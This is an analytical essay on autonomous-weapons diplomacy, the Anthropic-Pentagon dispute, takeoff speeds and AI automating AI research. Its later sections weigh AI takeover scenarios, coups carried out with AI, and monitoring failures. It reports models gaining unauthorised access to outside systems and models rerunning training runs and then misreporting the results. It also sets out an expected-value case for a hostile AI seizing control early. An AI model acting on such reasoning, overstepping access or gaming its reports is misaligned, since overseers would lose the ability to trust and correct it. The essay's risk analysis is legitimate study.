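At the review conference in Geneva, many states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

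The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Supporters first gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

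The states adopted that weaker text. A group of government experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

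Løvold, who favours a treaty, is right that Russia and the United States kept a veto over any binding result. The mandate obliges them to keep discussing a text, but no state has to change its weapons in the meantime. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

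### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier might also try to limit what a government does with its product. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to remove the two limits.

Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out ever using autonomous weapons, and he offered to help with research on making them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. A government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

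Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, and that laws and policies already dealt with both. They argued that a private company should not be able to veto an elected government's lawful decisions. They also worried that a supplier could restrict or alter a model that troops were relying on. Their argument about democratic authority is strong, since nobody elected Amodei. But it depends on the law setting adequate limits, and the main American policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

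In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The courts have disagreed about the designations, which the Pentagon made under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

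Trump's June order applied the government's position to every supplier. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

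Anthropic kept its limits and suffered for it, but the limits did not bind the Pentagon, which could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It said its contract contained similar limits but also allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. If every leading developer had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept limits or wait for weaker models.

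The dispute also shows that once a government has handed work to an AI model, even changing suppliers is hard. The Pentagon considered Claude a security risk, yet it needed a phase-out period, and the military reportedly used Claude in the war on Iran that began the day after Trump's announcement. A former National Security Agency official, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, described AI as a technology that the United States "cannot easily walk away from". Replacing Claude with another model still leaves the work with a machine, and returning it to people would take longer.

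### Restraint when it is costly

The landmine treaty is a useful test of whether restraint lasts, because its members accepted it when war in Europe seemed unlikely. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave because they had decided they might need mines to stop an invasion. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under similar strain, especially if its members' enemies had not joined.

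Most of the restraints that governments have kept on machine decisions required little sacrifice. The Navy lost nothing by teaching celestial navigation again. Patriot crews have had to ask permission to fire since 2003, but no missile arrived during the rest of that war to test the rule. Anthropic did suffer heavily for its restraint, but it is a company, and the government it refused could buy from other companies. There is no well-documented case of a state keeping an effective autonomous weapon out of service while an enemy gained a clear advantage from using one, but such weapons are new enough that few states have had to make this choice.

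Armed forces have sometimes held back other weapons even when the stakes were much higher. Germany had large stocks of nerve gas in the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield, even as it was losing. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason, and gas attacks are hard to hide. Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, because a drone can look the same whether a pilot or its software picks the target.

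## Hard takeoff, in which ability outruns the handover

Treaties and rules of engagement limit what people allow machines to do, so they would be little protection against an AI that could take control without anyone's permission. Some researchers think AI could become that capable within months of reaching roughly human level. If they are right, it hardly matters how many decisions armed forces have handed over by then.

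### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then improve on themselves, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

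Good's argument doesn't show that the explosion would be fast, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last or take much longer to design. Yudkowsky argued for a fast explosion in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total, but if each leads to 1.1, it keeps growing. Progress could therefore look ordinary until AI does slightly more of the research, and then accelerate sharply.

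Yudkowsky also used evolution to argue that a modest change in an AI's design might make it vastly more powerful. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Hanson replied that humans owe much of their power to culture, which accumulates over generations. Christiano objected that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers do select for useful abilities. He therefore expected developers to build many moderately powerful systems before an extremely powerful one.

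### Effort and resistance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A hard takeoff, which lasts days to months, overlaps with his fast and moderate categories.

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

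rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Effort means the skilled work and other resources that go into making the AI better. Resistance is how much effort a given improvement takes.

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and human researchers raise it by 1 a year. It doubles after one year, again after two more, and a third time after another four. Now suppose the AI does all the research, so the research effort always equals its ability. The table shows how strongly the growth in ability then depends on resistance.

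| Who does the research | Resistance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Constant | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| AI | Constant | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| AI | Halves each time ability doubles | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| AI | Doubles each time ability doubles | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If resistance stays constant, the AI needs about seven years to become a thousand times as able. If resistance halves each time the AI's ability doubles, the AI needs less than one year, and the last seven of its ten doublings take about six weeks in total. If resistance doubles each time, the AI improves no faster than it did when people were doing the research. A hard takeoff therefore requires that AI improves AI and that its ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

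Bostrom thought AI could be easy to improve once it was near human level. For example, researchers might already have more computing power than their methods could use well when they find the missing idea.

### Gaining power that nobody granted

Requiring a person to approve every weapon's use, loan and arrest would protect a government against many ordinary mistakes. But an AI far more capable than those people might mislead or outmanoeuvre them, and so gain power without being given their authority. Yudkowsky compares this to a chess game against a much stronger opponent, in which an amateur can predict that he will lose but not which moves will beat him.

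The comparison assumes that both sides start with equal forces. A decent amateur can beat the best chess program if the program starts without its queen and rooks, and people would start with all the armies, power stations and factories. No one has a good way to measure how large an advantage in ability would make up for that. The argument also requires an AI whose aims conflict with people's. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues report in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that, among experts who expect superintelligence soon, almost all agree that people could not control it unless researchers first solved the alignment problem. These experts disagree about whether researchers will solve it in time.

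A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. The holder could be an AI, or a state or company that controls one. It would be an AI takeover only if the AI itself held the lead, although people elsewhere might lose just as much power to a state or company.

Rapid progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. If ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's, but if ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that an AI with such a lead would also speed up military research, until its owner could cheaply disable an opponent's defences.

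Rivals might prevent this by stealing the leading model, and the leader would still have to turn designs into working weapons. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. This advantage in computing power makes an American lead more likely, but it doesn't show that the lead would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons.

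### The case for a slower takeoff

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. He argued that AI somewhat too weak to double output in a year would already be very valuable, so growth would speed up for years before that point. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, growth stays ordinary until AI suddenly kills everyone.

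A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test might still take most people by surprise. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy grows as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
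| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and it would pass the test if human output grew slightly. After one year growth is still below today's rate, but four years later the economy doubles in a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but still dangerous. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of takeoff, estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

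Computing power could also slow a takeoff, because researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips. A simple model treats labour and computing power as equally important:

speed of research = √(labour × computing power)

If labour and computing power matter equally to research, and AI multiplies the available labour by 100 while computing power stays the same, research goes 10 times as fast. If computing power matters four times as much as labour, the same increase makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Some steps may also take a fixed time. If a new model takes twelve months to develop and three of those are a training run that nobody can shorten, doing everything else instantly would make development only four times as fast.

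People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and could find ways to learn from smaller ones. Such researchers might also improve a model without repeating its longest training run. But no one knows how much this could reduce the need for experiments and long training runs.

Factories are slower to change. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, quarterly additions would take seven and a half years to grow a thousandfold. A takeoff lasting months would therefore have to come mostly from using existing chips better. That is possible, since better software needs no new factory, but an AI would still have to build things to transform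 the physical economy.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

AI already does a large part of the work at leading laboratories, though the companies measure that part in different ways. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, but this figure measures running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

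OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic has described a larger handover, in which people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The companies may be counting different things, since a project involves many small choices of direction but only one decision to start it. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, people have handed decisions to machines faster in AI research than in most military work.

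The strongest evidence that this work speeds up progress comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025, scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that other assumptions about how hard the tests are produce estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

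METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important reasoning. A change in how developers train AI may also explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

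If METR is right about the pace, AI must be adding a great deal of research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from training with more computing power and half from better methods. To double total progress while computing power grows at its old rate, researchers have to improve methods three times as fast. On the square-root model, that takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her guess for today to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

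Anthropic's staff estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12, which seems to confirm Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but researchers may be no better at judging their own speed.

Cotra's calculation gives some support to both sides, since it suggests that the feedback Good described has begun, but also that a roughly tenfold increase in labour only doubled the pace of progress. A hard takeoff requires the pace to keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

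### What AI researchers still do badly

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each the equivalent of 3,000 hours on a single AI chip, without internet access. The models had to match a recent human invention they had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

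Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played this down. Newer models that had probably seen the original paper still failed to match its result. This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace a whole research team in October 2026, although the test covered only one invention. These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas.

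Other tests show a similar gap. When Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model in fewer steps, the best ones got part of the way to the human record, but none found a fundamentally new method. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its own tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

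AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward correct answers automatically during training. Choosing a good research question is harder to reward, since the result may take months to arrive. Human researchers will limit the pace of research as long as AI stays weak at such choices, but if it learns to make them well, one of the main arguments for a slow takeoff will no longer apply.

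### The newest forecasts

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would stretch that year to about 18 months. By July they estimated 75%. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of research had already reached the level projected in the scenario for five months later. They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

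Christiano has changed his mind even more. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and thinks it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year.

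These are informed guesses, and several forecasters revised theirs sharply because of one heavily redacted report. But an early arrival would be a reason to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if AI could double it within one year by 2028, a four-year doubling would probably not have come first.

### Rapid progress over several years

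Many forecasts fall between a gradual handover and a hard takeoff, with AI going from useful to far beyond human ability in perhaps two to five years. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months. Three years at that rate is nine doublings, which would take an AI from tasks that fill a working day to tasks that fill about two working years.

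The argument for a gradual handover depends on people getting used to each grant of authority before they make the next. Officers could hardly do that if the software changed completely between exercises. A single upgrade might take a navy from approving each shot to setting only the goal. But a three-year takeoff, unlike a hard one, would give governments time to see failures, pass laws and hold elections. For much of that time, AI might still depend on the access and authority people gave it, so their choices would matter.

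Armed forces could replace little of their equipment in three years. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin in 2001 to build the F-35 fighter, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Even cheap weapons can be late. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of expendable autonomous drones within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline.

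Software can spread much faster, as Maven did in 2026, and commanders could use the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot more often without buying new launchers. In a takeoff lasting three years, armed forces could therefore hand over much of their targeting and planning while keeping most of their ships and aircraft.

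## How a gradual handover and a sudden takeover could be connected

The danger of a rapid handover depends on how it is connected to a takeover. The handover might amount to a takeover by itself, or it might give an AI the means for a sudden one. A sudden takeover might also come so early that the handover hardly matters. Alternatively, the handover's failures might alert people in time to prevent a sudden takeover.

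### Losing control through the handover alone

*What failure looks like* describes two scenarios, and in the first, nobody seizes power. Christiano notes that learning by trial and error requires a result that someone can measure fairly soon. A police force wants less crime, for example, but can measure only reported crime. Machines trained to improve such numbers will find ways to do it that nobody wanted, such as discouraging victims from reporting crimes.

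People had this problem long before AI. In Vietnam the US military judged its progress partly by counting enemy dead, which gave officers a reason to inflate the count. In 2026 the Pentagon planned to fund AI projects partly according to how much people use them. This is a mild example of the same problem, since use is easier to count than good decisions.

Christiano expects people to keep correcting bad measures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to follow, so they need machines to correct it, and those machines pursue measurable goals too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. By then most military force would probably consist of machines, so people who wanted to take back control would have little force of their own.

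The scenario assumes that AI makes measurable goals easier to reach without making other goals much easier to check. That may not hold, because an AI that can suppress crime reports could also interview thousands of residents and tell the mayor that they are afraid to go out. Christiano concedes that well-informed people might disagree about whether things were getting worse, because many would be getting richer and the machines' influence would look much like corporate lobbying. A loss of control is hard to prove or disprove if nobody can say when it happened. The best evidence would probably come from attempts at reform, which would show whether governments can still change a heavily automated institution.

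*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and people can no longer tell forged documents from real ones. Society could cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse.

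Whether disruptions accumulate depends on how well society recovers between them. Suppose each one removes 10 points of resilience out of 100, and society regains 8 before the next. After 25 disruptions and recoveries, resilience is down to 50, and a shock society could once have absorbed might destroy it. If society regains all 10 each time, the damage doesn't accumulate. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects fragility to increase overall. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The comparison is imperfect because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas people often repair institutions after a failure, as American regulators did after the Flash Crash.

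Her scenario also depends on more than the handover. It needs a triggering event at the end, and criminals, propagandists and governments do much of the damage by using AI as a tool. A society could collapse this way without any machine having much authority to make decisions, and no AI would necessarily be in charge afterwards.

### A handover that prepares a sudden takeover

A gradual shift of power doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. Sotala points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to become far more capable, and would start from a strong position.

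An AI might not need formal authority to take control. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* describes an AI that officially only advises a company, while people make every decision. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In one of his examples, Google follows such an adviser's strategy and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

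Sotala explains why an AI with hostile aims might act before it was sure of winning. Suppose that it has a 30% chance of seizing control now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is also a 60% chance that a rival AI will move first and end its chance of taking over. If it waits, it has a 40% chance of still being able to try and then a 60% chance of succeeding, or 24% overall. It does better by acting now, even though it will probably fail. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people, and it would warn the survivors.

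In Christiano's second scenario, many AI systems seek influence but behave well until people could no longer recover from a general failure of automation. Developers would try to remove such systems, but he argues that giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy also rewards those that only pretend to be. The same selection would apply to automated monitors. However, training changes a model in small steps, so influence-seeking might first appear in models too clumsy to benefit from it. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

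In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which gives some idea of what a general failure would be like. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days because technicians could restart the machines by hand and the machines did not resist. Recovery would take far longer if few people still knew how to run an airline without software, and it might fail altogether if the software resisted.

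Using systems from several suppliers would make the systems less likely to fail together. But the number of suppliers is a poor measure of safety if they train their models in similar ways. Many products also run on the same few models. The Pentagon aims to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, which could put a flawed model into many offices before anyone noticed the flaw.

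*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues from 2025, instead puts the handover after AI becomes superintelligent. In its darker ending, this happens inside one company while people still run almost everything else. The US government then gives the AI more and more authority, because its advice is excellent and China has a powerful AI too. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other, robots build factories and weapons, and in 2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons. Even after a hard takeoff, this AI depends on a handover, because it needs an economy that can run without people.

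That handover takes only about two years, which is much faster than armed forces normally buy equipment. In the story, this is plausible because governments fear losing to each other and the AI directs the construction. If governments refused to give the AI factories and robots, it would have to wait or take a much bigger risk. *AI 2027* therefore gives a reason to limit the handover even if a hard takeoff is likely.

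### Coups with machine forces

People, rather than AIs, might be the first to use a handover to seize power suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup. A head of state might command machines that obey any order he gives. An insider at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later installs, and the model might pass that loyalty on when it helps build its successors. A small group might also keep exclusive control of an AI far better than any other at hacking and strategy.

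A coup could become possible well before machines have replaced the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. A government that automates only 5% of its forces could therefore face a serious risk of a coup if those forces guard the capital. But an AI would probably need to control much more than those forces to gain permanent control over a whole society.

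A coup of this kind is a separate risk from an AI takeover, but some of the same precautions would apply to both, including testing for hidden loyalties and designing machines to refuse unlawful orders. Buying systems from several developers would also help, since no single insider could then control all of them.

Some precautions conflict. Trump's June 2026 order bars suppliers from disabling or altering military AI without approval, which makes it harder for a company to sabotage the armed forces. But it also means the company couldn't switch off machines that a president was using against Congress.

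The case for expecting such coups still rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, since no one has carried out a coup with autonomous weapons. The machines would have to work reliably in crowded streets, against human troops who might fight back. Plotters would also have to govern afterwards, although AI officials could make that easier too.

### A sudden takeover before the handover has gone far

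If AI became capable enough quickly enough, it might take control while people still made most decisions. Sotala argues that it could do this by excelling at a few dangerous skills, such as biological warfare, cyberattacks and social manipulation, without surpassing people at everything. How skilled it would have to be depends on the defences. An AI good enough at biology to threaten a country with no vaccine factories might be harmless to one that can produce a new vaccine in weeks.

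*What failure looks like* mostly describes a world that has adopted AI widely, but Christiano notes that faster progress makes such a world less likely. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across society. The most important handover would then happen within the laboratory, which might let AI write its code, choose its experiments and monitor its other models while militaries still required a human to approve every shot.

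The best objection is that an AI can't easily do without people at such an early stage, because they run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it working. If it killed or paralysed them, it might soon stop working too. It would first need robots or human helpers, and getting either would take time and attract attention. It might get around this by threatening or persuading people to keep working, or by secretly guiding a government that thought it was in charge. Each of these would be a very fast kind of handover.

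Restrictions on weapons would do little against such an AI. Security at laboratories would matter much more, as would an early warning that AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic uses a threshold for automated research as such a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold gives limited protection against rapid change if Anthropic can't tell whether its models have crossed it.

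### Failures as warnings

The most hopeful possibility is that AI will fail in small ways first and that people will respond. There is some evidence for this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. *Success without dignity*, a fairly optimistic essay on how the world might avoid an AI takeover, argues that people would have a nontrivial chance of avoiding one even if the research fields focused on the danger stopped growing.

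Warnings are useful only if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The company was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, until staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR in August.

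Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring, but the search also shows how much safety work people have handed over to AI. No human staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, so people have to trust one AI's judgment about whether others misbehaved.

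*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's findings, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter, which it had failed to notice earlier. An AI that was trying to hide something would presumably be harder to catch than a broken filter.

Developers can also respond to one warning in a way that prevents later ones. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits and tests can detect 80 of them. Training removes 90% of the detectable habits and 10% of the hidden ones, which leaves 8 that tests can detect and 18 that they can't. The tests then show a 90% improvement, but the true figure is 74%. The model is safer than before, but the tests can't detect most of its remaining bad habits. Cotra raises the related concern that companies may have taught their models to do well on alignment tests without making them trustworthy.

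*What failure looks like* makes a similar argument about society. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, which they may need to see before they accept an expensive solution. Aviation is an encouraging counterexample. Airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes, partly because pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. Learning from AI failures may be harder because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might hide its faults from investigators.

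### Why the risk was low in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers the company's models posed as of July. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous assessment. The report supports the new rating by arguing that the models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

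Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this reasoning for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

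The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much better access to data for its later study of research at Anthropic, but that study mainly addressed a different question.

If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve. A finding that July's models were safe would then be weak evidence that the following July's models are safe, even if Anthropic kept every safeguard. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, so a year's worth of improvement at the old pace would now take about six months. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its assessment that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. To keep the risk low, developers would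 have to improve alignment and monitoring at least as fast as their models gain the ability to get around them. METR's review gives little reason to think that they had done so by July.

### A toy model

A simple model can show how ability, delegation and safeguards might interact. All its numbers are invented. Let C be AI's ability on a scale where 100 is enough to take control without any help from the handover, and let D be the percentage of society's critical functions that machines run. Both grow steadily, with t in years:

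C = 20 + 10t

D = 10 + 10t

A takeover becomes possible when

C ≥ 100 − 0.8D

In this model, each extra 10% of functions that people delegate to machines reduces the ability an AI needs for a takeover by 8 points. After four years, machines run half of the functions, so the ability needed has fallen from 100 to 60. The AI's ability has also reached 60, so a takeover has just become possible. The table compares this case with three others.

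| Case | When a takeover becomes possible | Share run by machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and delegation both grow | Year 4 | 50% |
| Delegation stays at 10% | Year 7.2 | 10% |
| Ability jumps to 100 in year 1 | Year 1 | 20% |
| Safeguards add 10 points a year to the ability required | Year 9 | 100% |

The handover brings the danger forward by 3.2 years, but this depends heavily on the figure of 0.8. If it were 0.2, the handover would bring the danger forward by only 1.3 years, from year 7.8 to year 6.5. Nobody knows the real figure. It would be high if an AI could use most of the functions that people had delegated, and low if separate systems ran those functions and didn't cooperate.

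In the jump case, the handover makes no difference. People still run 80% of the functions, but an ability of 100 would be enough for a takeover even if they ran all of them. The handover matters more if the jump is smaller. An AI that reached 86 in year 1 could take over if machines ran 20% of the functions, because the required ability would then be 84. It could not take over if machines ran 10%, because the requirement would be 92.

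The result is extremely sensitive to how fast safeguards improve. A takeover becomes possible in year 8 if they add 9 points a year instead of 10, but never becomes possible if they add 11. In that case, machines run everything by year 9, so further delegation can't lower the requirement for a takeover, and safeguards then improve slightly faster than AI does. Real safeguards wouldn't produce such a clean result, but a small difference in their rate of improvement could still matter a great deal.

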